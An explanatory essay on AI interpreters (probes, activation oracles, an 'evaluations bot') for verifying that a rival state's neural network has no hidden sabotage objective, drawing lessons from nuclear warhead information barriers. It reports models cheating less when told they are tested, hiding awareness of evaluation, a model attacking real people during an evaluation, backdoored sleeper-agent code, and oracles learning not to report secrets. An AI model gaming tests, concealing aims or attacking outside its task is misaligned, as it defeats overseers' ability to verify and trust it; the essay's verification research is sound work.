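# Narrow AI interpreters for inspecting a rival's neural network: what limits on the tool do for trust, and what they cost

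## What does an AI interpreter do, and what must each side trust?

An AI interpreter is an AI system, or a smaller trained tool, that examines the inside of a neural network and reports what it finds. Researchers build interpreters because modern networks are too large for people to read unaided. Interpreters might also be useful in arms control. If two rival states agreed not to train their AI systems for certain purposes, an interpreter could check whether a network has an aim that the agreement forbids. Both states would then depend on the interpreter's report, and the interpreter is itself AI that somebody built.

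### Why the weights do not show the aim

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Engineers write a training procedure to set the weights rather than choosing them one by one. The procedure runs the network on an example, measures the error in the output, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. As a result, people specify how models learn, "but not what they learn", as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks.

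In ordinary software, a programmer who hides a sabotage routine has to write a line that checks for the right moment, and a patient reader of the source code can find that line. In a neural network, the same check is spread over many weights, most of which also do other work. Measuring the network from outside does not help either. Nuclear inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by its radiation, but *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, a trade-press article from Help Net Security, points out that a model's weights and code give off no comparable signal.

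A hidden objective is an aim that somebody has trained into a network and that the network does not disclose when asked. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that such objectives are possible and hard to remove. As Barez and colleagues recount the experiment, the researchers trained language models (networks that produce text) to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. They then applied the standard remedies, including adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against them. The sabotage survived every remedy, and adversarial training often taught the model to hide it better. It probably survived because a model writes good code when its safety training prompts don't contain "2024", so there is no error to correct and the weights behind the sabotage don't change.

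### Tests that a network can recognise

An inspector could skip the inside of the network and test it on many prompts, but would find a planted trigger only by guessing it or stumbling on it. Capable models can also often tell a test from real use, and at least one of them behaves differently as a result. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, placed Claude Fable 5.2, a recent model from the American company Anthropic, in a test environment designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line at the top of the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, reports one environment and one added line, and calls the work very tentative. Still,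 everybody knows an inspection is a test, so a network with this habit would behave better during the inspection than afterward.

The inspector cannot count on the network to disclose that it has recognized a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time and disclosed this in 2.3% of interactions.

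### Tools for reading the inside

Interpreters mostly work on activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, activations change with every prompt. They may contain information that never reaches the output, but there are billions of them, and a single activation doesn't mean much on its own.

A probe is a very small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property. They collect activations from cases with and without the property, then fit a weighted sum, *w · h + b*, where *h* is the list of activations at one point in the network and *w* and *b* are the numbers that the probe learns. A high result means that the property is probably present. Barez and colleagues report that, in follow-up work on the 2023/2024 models, probes of this kind predicted whether the trigger was active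 with a score above 99%, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. That score is strikingly high, but researchers had planted the trigger themselves. A probe on its own shows only that information is present in the activations. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers change the activations and watch what happens.

An activation oracle is a language model that takes in a network's activations and answers questions about them in words. Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a large and varied mix of tasks so that users could ask them any question, including kinds not seen in training. The usual method is to copy the target network (the network under inspection), add a small set of extra weights, and train those weights on pairs of activations and answers. To inspect the target, the user inserts its recorded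 activations into reserved places in the oracle's prompt and types a question after them. The answers are easy to read but not always useful. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test of publicly released oracles on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

An investigating agent is an AI system that goes further by deciding for itself what to try next. It picks a prompt, looks at the response, perhaps runs a probe or questions an oracle, and follows up whatever looks odd. Anthropic's audits combine tools and judgement in a related way. As cheema (2026) describes them in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores how firmly the internal readings connect some state, such as awareness of a test, to a choice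 the model made. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Fable's sibling model, 43% of transcripts scored six or more out of ten on test awareness. cheema finds the company's wording too confusing to establish how common the awareness is, which is a reason to be careful with verdicts that pass through several layers of AI before a person sees them.

### Two states and one network

Suppose that State A has trained a new network that writes software. Companies in many countries will use its code, and some of it will end up in the power grid and hospitals of State B, A's rival. B suspects that A has trained the network to leave security holes in code for B's systems and to write clean code for everyone else. This would be the 2023/2024 trick with a country as the trigger instead of a year. A denies it, and the two states agree to have an interpreter examine the network and give a verdict on whether it has been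 trained to sabotage B's systems.

State A, the host, owns the target network and risks losing its secrets. State B, the inspector, wants to know what the network is built to do. The worst outcome for B is being told the network is clean when it isn't.

The interpreter solves only part of their problem. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list three requirements for an evaluation between states: the evaluators must have the right network, since A could present a harmless one and deploy another; both sides must be able to protect their sensitive information; and the evaluation must measure what it is supposed to measure. To detect a swapped network, they propose a secure enclave, which is hardware that runs agreed code out of its owner's reach and can prove which code it ran. The enclave computes a short fingerprint of the weights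 and code at inspection, and B compares it with the fingerprint at deployment. They consider this problem mostly solved in principle, but have doubts about whether existing chips would hold up against a determined state. They regard making evaluations effective as a long-term scientific job, and this is the part an interpreter would have to help with.

### Three fears

A is afraid that the interpreter will leak secrets. The interpreter needs deep access to the network, and anyone who copies the weights has the network. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, warns that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information, especially models, data and code. An interpreter that writes long reports could reveal A's training methods by accident. If B helped build it, it could also deliberately smuggle out pieces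 of the weights, encoded in its choice of words. The host's check that an inspection device cannot leak secrets is called certification, a term from nuclear arms control.

If A built the interpreter, B has to worry that A trained it to report "clean" whenever it inspects A's network. The interpreter would then have a hidden objective of its own, and B would have the same problem with the interpreter that it had with the network. Authentication, also a nuclear term, is the inspector's check that the device reports truthfully. If B builds the interpreter, A has to worry about a false accusation. B's problem is worse with an activation oracle, because the oracle is usually a retrained copy of the network B wants to inspect.

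Authentication also has to catch unintended failures. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to play a game in which the model gives hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained oracles on the activations of these secretive models. These oracles were worse at identifying the secret word than an oracle trained on the original, unmodified model, which named it exactly in 94% of cases. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word did so in 71% of cases, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret word in only 35%.

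These figures come from the setting where the effect was clearest. With models that had learned to refuse questions about the word, every oracle did worse and the gaps were smaller. Probes could still find the word inside the failing oracles, so the oracles had received the information but learned not to report it. Even if A trained an oracle on its own network in good faith, the oracle could learn not to report the one thing B wants to know.

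Both states share the remaining fear, that a capable interpreter has aims of its own. It might favour the target network, or want something that neither government wants, and slant its verdict accordingly. The experiments above give no evidence that today's interpreters do this, but there is evidence that capable models take serious actions outside their assigned task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity evaluation, attempted an attack on real people who had no part in it. In replays, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. This unsanctioned behaviour falls short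 of a settled plan, but it is still a serious concern for anyone choosing an interpreter, because a model that can justify an attack with bad reasoning can presumably justify a false verdict the same way.

The amount of checking required depends on the size of the trusted core, meaning the parts of a system that must work as claimed before anyone has reason to believe its result. Security engineers call this the trusted computing base. For a probe, it includes a few thousand learned numbers, the examples they were learned from, a short program and the hardware. For an activation oracle, it includes a whole language model with billions of weights. Nobody can understand that model by reading its weights, which is also why the inspected network needed an interpreter.

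### A jointly built evaluations bot

Scher and Thiergart sketch an arrangement that would address both the leak and the rigged verdict. In their view, a serious evaluation may involve repeated experiments on a network and even retraining it, with direct access to the weights. No government would readily let a rival's experts do that. Instead, the two countries would jointly design an AI system, an "Evaluations Bot", to do the work in a data centre that both trust. The bot could attack the network with prompts that it adapts to the replies, as a human tester would. It would see everything sensitive, but only a harmless final result would come out. Scher and Thiergart call this "zero-knowledge" work, a term they say they borrow loosely from cryptography, where it refers to a mathematical proof that reveals nothing except the truth of a claim.

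Trust in the bot depends mainly on both countries having designed it together. Each could then, in theory, be confident that it has no backdoor for leaking secrets and is good enough for the job. In the running example, A's engineers would look for ways the bot might leak the weights, and B's would look for ways it might be biased toward A.

Their estimate covers AI systems that work on sensitive data and release only a non-sensitive result, a category that includes the bot. They rate the feasibility of such systems "medium" and estimate that they would take one to four years. "Medium" means that the system requires some new technology, but that fewer than 200 experts could probably produce it in a year. All their estimates assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They describe their assumptions as very optimistic and have low confidence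 in most of the figures. The estimated period starts only when governments commit themselves, so the two years since the report appeared are not evidence for or against the estimate.

Joint design protects much less against an interpreter with aims of its own, because two teams of engineers can agree on every step of a training procedure and still not know what the network learned from it. Scher and Thiergart briefly note that a model capable enough for some task may not be trustworthy, and add that the models would have to resist jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its rules. In A and B's case, the jailbreak could come from the target network itself, since the bot has to read that network's output.

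### Four limits on an interpreter

One response to that worry is to limit the interpreter. Four limits are available, and each restricts something different.

A single-task interpreter answers one fixed question. For A and B, the question would be whether the network has a trained aim of sabotaging B's systems, and the tool could not answer any other, such as what data A used in training. A probe is single-task by construction. Language models can be single-task too. Karvonen and colleagues note that before the general-purpose oracles, researchers had trained decoders for particular jobs, such as answering questions about the standing instructions a model had received.

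Unlike an investigating agent, a non-agentic interpreter runs a fixed procedure and does not choose its own experiments or actions. The two states might agree in advance on ten thousand coding tasks, the layers at which to record activations, and the calculation that turns the recordings into a verdict. The interpreter, which could still be a large language model, would go through the list and stop.

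A myopic interpreter gives no weight to what happens after its current answer. Its report would not depend on whether A later deploys the network, whether the treaty survives, or whether anyone uses the interpreter again. Myopia limits what the system aims at without reducing its abilities.

Restricted output means the interpreter may give only answers from a short agreed list, such as yes or no. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives an example. The researchers gave an activation oracle a single activation from a model and asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. In one version, an added instruction forced the next word to be one of those two. They asked with the options in both orders, because an oracle may favour whichever it read last. But they recorded the difference between the oracle's numerical scores for the two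 words, which carries more information than the word alone. A and B would have to agree whether such a number may leave the room.

An interpreter can have any of these limits without the others. A probe that reports only "yes" or "no" meets all four, if only because it is too simple to predict the future and so can't be influenced by such predictions. The evaluations bot, which plans its own attacks and examines whatever it finds, comes close to meeting only one, the restriction on output.

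## What did nuclear arms control learn from simple inspection devices?

Since the late 1980s, government laboratories have been building inspection tools that are about as limited as a yes-or-no probe. These tools measure a nuclear warhead by a fixed procedure and show either "pass" or "fail". The inspector needs to know what the object is, but the host cannot let anyone look at it closely, which is much like the problem State A and State B have with A's network.

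Treaties have mostly avoided this problem. Agreements between the United States and Russia counted warheads indirectly, through the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them, according to Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. A treaty limiting the total number of warheads would also have to cover those in storage, and inspectors would have to confirm that each object submitted for dismantling is a real warhead. Otherwise a state could hand over dummies and keep its weapons. American officials tested this kind of inspection in the 1960s. Their 1969 report, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, concluded that demonstrating the destruction of warheads would reveal many design secrets even at the lowest level of intrusion.

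### A device that shows only pass or fail

The material in a warhead gives off gamma rays, and a detector can count how many arrive at each energy. This spectrum depends on which isotopes the warhead contains, how much of each, and how they are arranged. It is good evidence that the object is a warhead, but a physicist could also use it to work out parts of the design.

An information barrier is a device that takes in this spectrum, runs a calculation on it and displays only the verdict. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes what each side needs from it. The host must be confident that no side channel leaks the spectrum, even when the device malfunctions. The inspector must be confident that the device has no hidden switch, meaning a concealed feature that lets the host force a "pass". The inspector's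 job is harder because the barrier also hides the evidence that would support the verdict.

Engineers have programmed these devices in two ways. With the attribute method, the device checks whether the object has agreed properties. AVNG, a device built in Russia with support from American laboratories, checked that plutonium was present, that there was more than 2 kg of it, and that the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. Its builders demonstrated it to a joint Russian and American audience in 2009, using several kilograms of plutonium. The method needs no stored secrets, and the parties can test the device on unclassified material. However, it cannot identify the type of warhead, and a well-chosen lump of plutonium might pass. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that the list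 of attributes can also be sensitive, because it has to describe real warheads.

With the template method, the device compares the object's spectrum with one recorded earlier from a reference warhead. Yan and Glaser report that specialists generally consider this method harder to cheat. But the inspector has to believe that the reference, or "golden warhead", is genuine. One solution is to pick it at random from warheads deployed on missiles, where a state is unlikely to keep dummies. The parties also have to store the template securely between inspections, and each template works only for one type of warhead.

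In *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, Seager, Mitchell and colleagues describe a device from Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, that reduces each spectrum to 17 numbers before comparing it, so its templates are small. A steel plate separates the processor that handles the secret data from the one that runs the display, and during a measurement only whole-number codes for fixed messages pass between them. An earlier Sandia system had been confirming the identity of warhead cores at an American weapons plant since 1994. That system didn't have to guard against a rival's hidden switch, because the owner was checking its own property.

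### Rules that suit both host and inspector

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, listed the design principles for certification and for authentication and found the two lists nearly identical, even though the host wants the device to reveal less and the inspector wants it to reveal more. Both include a simple device that does its job and has no extra features, parts that people can inspect completely, and documentation good enough for an outsider to build a replica. Each side should also refuse any black box from the other, meaning any part of the design that it does not fully understand.

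The lists agree because the same spare feature could serve either kind of cheating. An unnecessary memory chip, for example, could store a spectrum for the inspector to collect, or instructions that make the device pass the host's dummies. The lists differ mostly in emphasis. The host worries more about what the device reveals when it breaks or loses power, while the inspector worries more about tampering, because the host controls the building where the device is kept.

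Even with a good design, each side wants to be the last to examine the device before it is used. MacArthur and colleagues propose a six-step procedure to get around this:

1. Both sides develop the device together, and each keeps an identical reference copy.
2. The host certifies several copies.
3. The inspector randomly picks one copy for the inspection and at least one more to take home. Any others go into storage under joint seal as spares.
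4. The inspector examines the copy taken home, using any test it likes.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy at the inspection site.
6. They use it together on the warhead.

The host has the last private look at the device, but does not know which copy the inspector will use. Suppose the host makes ten copies and rigs five, and taking a copy apart always exposes the rigging. If the inspector takes one copy home and uses another, the host gets away with cheating 28% of the time (5/10 × 5/9). If the inspector takes five home, the host's best chance drops to 10%, which it gets by rigging a single copy. More copies give the inspector more confidence but cost more, and MacArthur and colleagues note the trade-off needed more study. They also knew of no comprehensive study of step 5, which is a problem because a realistic test needs kilograms of weapons material inside the host's own facility.

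The procedure assumes that both states want the agreement to work. Either can veto the design, and most treaties are reciprocal, so a host that abuses its position will soon be inspecting the other country and may be treated the same way. Reciprocity restrains A only if B also has a network that A wants to inspect.

Random selection would be less useful for an AI interpreter. It catches a host that has tampered with some copies, but not a fault in the design that all the copies share. A fingerprint of the file can prove that software copies are identical. B has to worry about the training that produced the file, and would have to check that some other way, perhaps by rebuilding the interpreter from an agreed recipe.

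### Checking a warhead with an Apple IIe

Kütt and Glaser took simplicity much further than earlier projects had. They built an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s, adding an ordinary gamma-ray detector and two circuit cards of their own design. The computer's 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor.

When a gamma ray hits the detector, it produces a voltage pulse whose height depends on the ray's energy. One of the cards converts the height to a number from 0 to 255, and the computer adds one to the tally for that number. It stops at 262,144 counts. At 2,000 counts a second, a typical rate one metre from a warhead, this takes two to three minutes. The computer then merges the 256 tallies into 12 wide bins and compares them with the 12 bins of the template:

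χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ, for i = 1 to 12

Here *Mᵢ* is the count in bin *i* for the inspected object, and *Tᵢ* is the template's count in the same bin. If the template has 1,000 counts in a bin and the object has 1,100, that bin adds 100²/1,000, or 10, to the total. This is the chi-squared test, a standard measure of how far a set of counts departs from the expected counts. A small total means the spectra match.

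Kütt and Glaser set the limit for passing at 100 but call that choice arbitrary. Parties to a real treaty would have to negotiate it, because genuine warheads of the same type differ slightly with age and manufacture. The device rejects genuine warheads if the limit is too low, and its miss rate rises if the limit is too high.

They tested the device with a cobalt source as the genuine warhead and the same source plus a little caesium as the fake. They measured each 150 times, and the totals for the two were clearly separate. That is a good result for such an old computer, but the test used small laboratory sources and one kind of fake, and nobody tried to design a fake whose readings in the 12 bins would pass as genuine.

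Kütt and Glaser give two reasons why old hardware should make hidden switches less of a worry. First, it has so little computing power that hiding a working backdoor in it would be extremely difficult. The whole program takes up about 4,000 bytes. Second, the processor's makers in the 1970s had no idea that anyone would use it to inspect warheads, so they could hardly have sabotaged it for that purpose. Enthusiasts have since photographed the chip and reconstructed its full circuit, which gives inspectors a reference to check it against. The two added cards are new, so the argument about age doesn't apply to them, although their designs are public.

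An older inspection device can be easier to trust because it was made before anyone had a reason to rig it, but this argument is hard to apply to an AI interpreter. A probe or an activation oracle has to learn from the target network's own activations, so some of its training must happen after the target exists, when both states already know what they would gain by rigging the interpreter.

### Thirty years without an accepted device

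Kütt and Glaser write that after about thirty years of research, nobody had demonstrated a viable inspection system with an information barrier. By "viable" they mean that the host would let the device measure secret objects and the inspector would have high confidence in the result, which might require access to the equipment afterward. A year later, Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2020), to which Glaser belongs, still described the certification and authentication of information barriers as "extremely difficult".

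The inspection devices had a narrow task, a fixed procedure, almost nothing to display and no aims of their own. Even so, the dispute over trust moved to the electronics behind the display. In the terms used for AI interpreters, restricting the output did not shrink the trusted core. This suggests that restricting an AI interpreter's output will not be enough to make it trusted.

The lessons about simplicity are less clear, because most of the devices were not simple. Nearly all their designers praised simplicity, but one American device used five computers and its successor ran on a version of Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser blame the failures on a lack of trust in electronics of this kind. They built a much simpler device to find out whether it would do better, but it has not had a real trial either.

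Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, have since removed the software altogether. They argue that vintage computers only reduce the problem, because somebody still has to authenticate the stored program. Their barrier has about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to check by X-ray or by taking it apart. The raw signal passes through only 15 of them. The device fires neutrons at an object and counts how many get through in two agreed energy ranges. It distinguished a plate of highly enriched uranium from one of depleted uranium by a margin that chance would produce about one time in a billion.

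The drawback is that measuring something else means physically changing the circuit. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that a saboteur could still swap a component during manufacture or shipping, and that they have not dealt with authenticating the detector, the cables or the neutron source. They tested flat plates, which are much simpler than a warhead. Even so, an inspector can finish checking a few hundred visible parts, which isn't possible with a modern chip.

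Politics may explain more of the thirty years than engineering does. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) argue that the main obstacles to robust nuclear verification have been political, though technology has limited it too. The history of the treaties supports this. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, point out that the American–Russian treaty of 1991 had elaborate verification rules, the 2002 treaty had none, and New START brought strict rules back in 2010. Changes in detector technology don't explain that pattern. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026), and according to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of warheads under an agreement with another. The devices have therefore never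 been tested under a treaty that needed them. Their history is weak evidence against simplicity as a route to trust, though it also includes no case in which simplicity succeeded.

### A trained network as the inspector

Some physicists have tried to avoid recording the secret at all. In a scheme that Glaser, Barak and Goldston published in 2014, neutrons pass through the warhead and leave bubbles in an array of detectors that contain no electronics. The host preloads each detector with enough bubbles that a genuine warhead would bring them all to the same agreed total. If material is missing, the totals are uneven. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, say that sensitive information "is never measured and so does not need to be hidden". The scheme is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, but like other template methods it requires a golden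 warhead.

In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (2025), Lyu, Lyu and colleagues at the China Institute of Atomic Energy proposed replacing the golden warhead with a neural network. In their scheme, the host first declares its nuclear material. The two sides then jointly simulate neutrons striking many real and fake warheads, train a network to tell them apart, and seal the finished program.

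During the inspection, a plastic plate with 400 holes stands between the warhead and the detectors. The host fills 60% of the holes with plastic rods in a pattern the inspector does not know. The plate scatters the neutrons so that the detector readings no longer show the warhead's shape. The inspector feeds the readings to the network, which returns 1 for a real warhead or 0 for a fake. The host and inspector can repeat the measurement with other patterns.

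Lyu and colleagues tested this only in simulation and give no figure for its accuracy. In their main fakes, they either lowered the uranium's enrichment from about 96% to 49% or removed 4 kg of the 12 kg core. The network is supposed to detect whether there is enough uranium-235, at a high enough enrichment, for a chain reaction, so loose pieces of uranium that meet this standard count as a real warhead. Lyu and colleagues regard this as a strength because it suggests the verdict does not depend on the secret design. An inspector might disagree, since a host could hand over loose uranium and keep the assembled weapon.

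The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector*, reprinted from the South China Morning Post, lists three hurdles for the project: training and testing the AI on secret nuclear data, convincing China's military leaders that it would not leak, and persuading other countries, especially the United States, to give up their older methods. It reports that only the training and testing had been completed. Outsiders cannot check even that very well, because the published paper gives full details only for a simplified warhead model that was already public. The proposal has drawn little published response. Kowitt and colleagues describe it in one neutral sentence before presenting a device that uses no software.

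The sealed network is hard to reconcile with the ban on black boxes, because it would be a black box to both states. As with the jointly built evaluations bot, they could watch every stage of the training and still not know what the network had learned. That might be tolerable for this network because both sides know the physics behind the simulations, and each could invent its own fake warheads and see whether the network catches them.

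### What a warhead has that a hidden objective lacks

The correct answers in the Chinese training data come from physics, so American and Chinese physicists would agree on whether a simulated object contains enough enriched uranium. The simpler devices can be checked against physics too. Plutonium gives off gamma rays at known energies, so the two sides can test whether a detector responds correctly to a known sample. Physics also limits cheating, because a cheater has to find an object that gives off the right radiation.

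Nobody has agreed on how to measure a hidden objective. To use the attribute method on A's network, A and B would need a quantity that rises with the network's intention to sabotage B, and a threshold at which the network violates the agreement. A probe produces a number, but somebody has to train it on labelled examples of sabotage, and B does not know what, if anything, A planted.

The template method has a problem at an earlier step, because A and B would need a golden network that both knew to be free of hidden objectives. They could perhaps train one together. But a new network, unlike another warhead of the same type, is supposed to differ from earlier ones, so A's network would differ from the golden one in many innocent ways, and A and B would have no rule for deciding which differences matter.

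The two inspections also differ in whether they must confirm that something is present or absent. A state that submits a warhead for dismantling claims that something is there, and a detector can confirm it in minutes. By contrast, A claims that its network has no aim of sabotaging B, and such an aim might show up only in circumstances that the interpreter never tries.

Panda and McKeon warn AI researchers that the definitions in a verification agreement are "really annoying (and critical)". Warhead negotiators could argue about measurable quantities such as mass and isotope ratios. A and B could agree to inspect a neural network with a 1970s processor, 12 bins and a one-line formula, but they would still have no reference values to put into the formula.

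## What is gained and lost by limiting an interpreter to one task?

A and B have no reference values for a hidden objective, so they need a tool that learns from examples what one looks like. They can still decide how much it has to learn. A very small tool that does only one task leaves less to check, and the case for simple warhead detectors is similar. But a large language model doesn't leave less to check just because it has learned to answer a single question.

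### From four thousand numbers to eight billion

The narrowest interpreter in common use is the linear probe. A standard curve turns its weighted sum of activations, *w · h + b*, into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a sum of 3 gives about 95%. Llama-3.1-8B, the small open model studied in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), has 4,096 activations at each layer for every word or word fragment it processes. A probe on one layer learns one weight for each activation plus the constant *b*, which makes 4,097 numbers, slightly fewer than the number of transistors in the Apple IIe's processor.

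In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) built a probe for deception by giving a model each factual statement twice as if it were the model's own reply, once after an instruction to act as an honest person and once after an instruction to act as a deceptive one. They averaged the activations over the reply, leaving out the last five word fragments so that the probe could not just learn whether the statement was true. They then fitted the probe's weights to tell the two conditions apart, for which about 200 statements were enough.

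A and B could each fit the probe themselves, so neither would have to trust the other's numbers. The usual fitting method has exactly one best solution, so two teams that apply it to the same activations will get the same probe, apart from rounding.

The teams can't tell which property a probe detects by reading its 4,097 numbers. The property depends on the examples, and above all on the wording of the instructions. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes worked, while the layer, the facts and the part of the reply each explained less than 3%. A probe's trusted core therefore includes a few sentences of plain English. Both sides can read them, but A would benefit from wording that produces a weak probe, and B could discover the weakness only by testing.

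The next more complex tool is a language model trained to answer one kind of question, like the early decoders that answered questions about a model's standing instructions. Training may change only a small set of added weights, but every answer still depends on the original weights too. With an eight-billion-weight model, the trusted core is about two million times larger than a probe's and much harder to reproduce from an agreed recipe.

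A general activation oracle can be the same size as a narrow one. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on about a million examples, which took the equivalent of 10 hours on one high-end AI chip for an eight-billion-weight model. A general oracle has more training examples to check, but almost all of the growth in the trusted core comes from using a language model at all. It also lets the user ask anything, which mainly worries A, since B could ask about A's data or methods.

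### A fixed question does not make a simple tool

A large model tuned for one task keeps most of its knowledge and abilities. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that when publicly released oracles were asked about topics that Chinese models censor, what the oracles had learned in their own original training dominated the answers. The paper also describes "text inversion", in which an oracle reconstructs the text near an activation and paraphrases it, without reading anything deeper.

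An oracle that answered only the sabotage question could still take both shortcuts. It could reconstruct the code that A's network was writing, review it as a programmer would, and answer from that review. The answer might well be right, but B could have learned as much by reading the code, and this method would miss any flaw too subtle for a reviewer to notice.

Anthropic, whose researchers helped develop activation oracles, notes that an oracle could draw conclusions that the network itself never drew. A network might represent several facts about a user without representing that the user is Irish, and the oracle could infer this from those facts. A's network might likewise represent that its customer is a power company in B, and separately make an unintentional mistake in the code. An oracle that combined the two could report sabotage. Probes are appealing partly because a weighted sum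 can do much less reasoning of its own.

Limiting the interpreter to one question reduces A's risk of leaks, because B can't ask it about anything else. It helps B much less, because B still has to trust billions of weights. It also does little to address the fear that a capable interpreter has aims of its own, since training it to answer one question wouldn't necessarily remove them.

A fixed question makes testing easier even when the model is large. A and B could devote all their testing to networks with known sabotage and count how often the interpreter misses it. Nobody can test a general oracle on every question it might receive, and a good record on some questions is weak evidence of how it will do on the rest.

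### What an oracle gains from varied training

Karvonen and colleagues compared narrow and broad training. They first trained the oracle on questions about a model's standing instructions, then added yes-or-no questions about texts, and then added a task in which the oracle predicts the words before or after an activation. Training on all three gave the best results in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. Adding the third task still helped on most measures when the researchers held the total at 400,000 examples, so the improvement didn't come only from having more examples.

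The broad oracles also found things they were not trained to find. The researchers trained them only on activations from unmodified models, then tested them on versions with planted secrets. On models that hint at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that looks inside a network. (Bersia and Gaintseva's 94% came from a different model and set-up.) On models that secretly follow coded instructions, the scores were 59% and 52%, respectively.

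These results show that an oracle can recover an undisclosed aim without examples of it, which is what B would like. But an oracle that is wrong about the secret word four times out of five can't support an accusation or an acquittal. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrongly and were not trained to express uncertainty.

Although trained only on questions about standing instructions, the narrow oracles roughly matched the best earlier tools on all three tests of secret-keeping. But their accuracy was sensitive to the size of the training steps. On models that encode a user's gender but deny knowing it, the best step size gave 91% accuracy and the second best only 65%. To choose the right size, B would need a test network whose secret it already knew. These oracles were still trained to answer many different questions, so the experiment doesn't show how well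 an oracle trained on just one would work.

*Current Activation Oracles* is more discouraging about broad training. It describes three tests in which reconstructing nearby text could not help:

- The oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it. It gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was.
- It had to detect that a model had changed its answer to please the user, when the model's written reasoning never mentioned the user.
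- It had to identify what was confusing a model about a logic puzzle with a missing piece of information.

The oracles performed at or near chance on all three tasks. They did better on tasks closer to their training, such as predicting neighbouring words or choosing among several plausible reasons why a model had changed course. They could also detect that somebody had slightly altered the model's activations before the change showed in its text.

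A follow-up, *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reports "modest but significant" reductions in vagueness and made-up answers. Its researchers trained oracles on text that the target model had written and on questions that an oracle could not answer from nearby text. Giving the oracle activations from several layers at once improved training but did not substantially improve test results.

Together, these experiments support giving an oracle varied training, with plenty of examples close to the question that matters, rather than training it on one question alone. For A and B, those would have to be examples of sabotage.

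### Lies that a probe has not met

Probes do worse than oracles on unfamiliar cases because they have no general knowledge to draw on. Researchers often score probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen honest answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Natarajan and colleagues found that probes trained and tested on the same collection of deceptions scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten collections. A generic probe, trained on honest and deceptive instructions, averaged 0.689 across the ten. Picking the best instructions for each collection in hindsight raised the average to 0.797. On one collection of lies told under pressure, the generic probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, while a probe designed around pressure scored 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues therefore advise organisations to decide which type of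 deception they fear and build a probe for it. B knows roughly which type it fears but doesn't know what that deception looks like inside A's network.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, studied why probes fail on new cases. They trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading, compared with 0.936 for a probe trained on such reports. On sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, it scored 0.606, compared with 0.869 for a probe trained on sandbagging. The activations contained the information needed to detect both kinds of deception, but the role-play probe relied on the wrong features.

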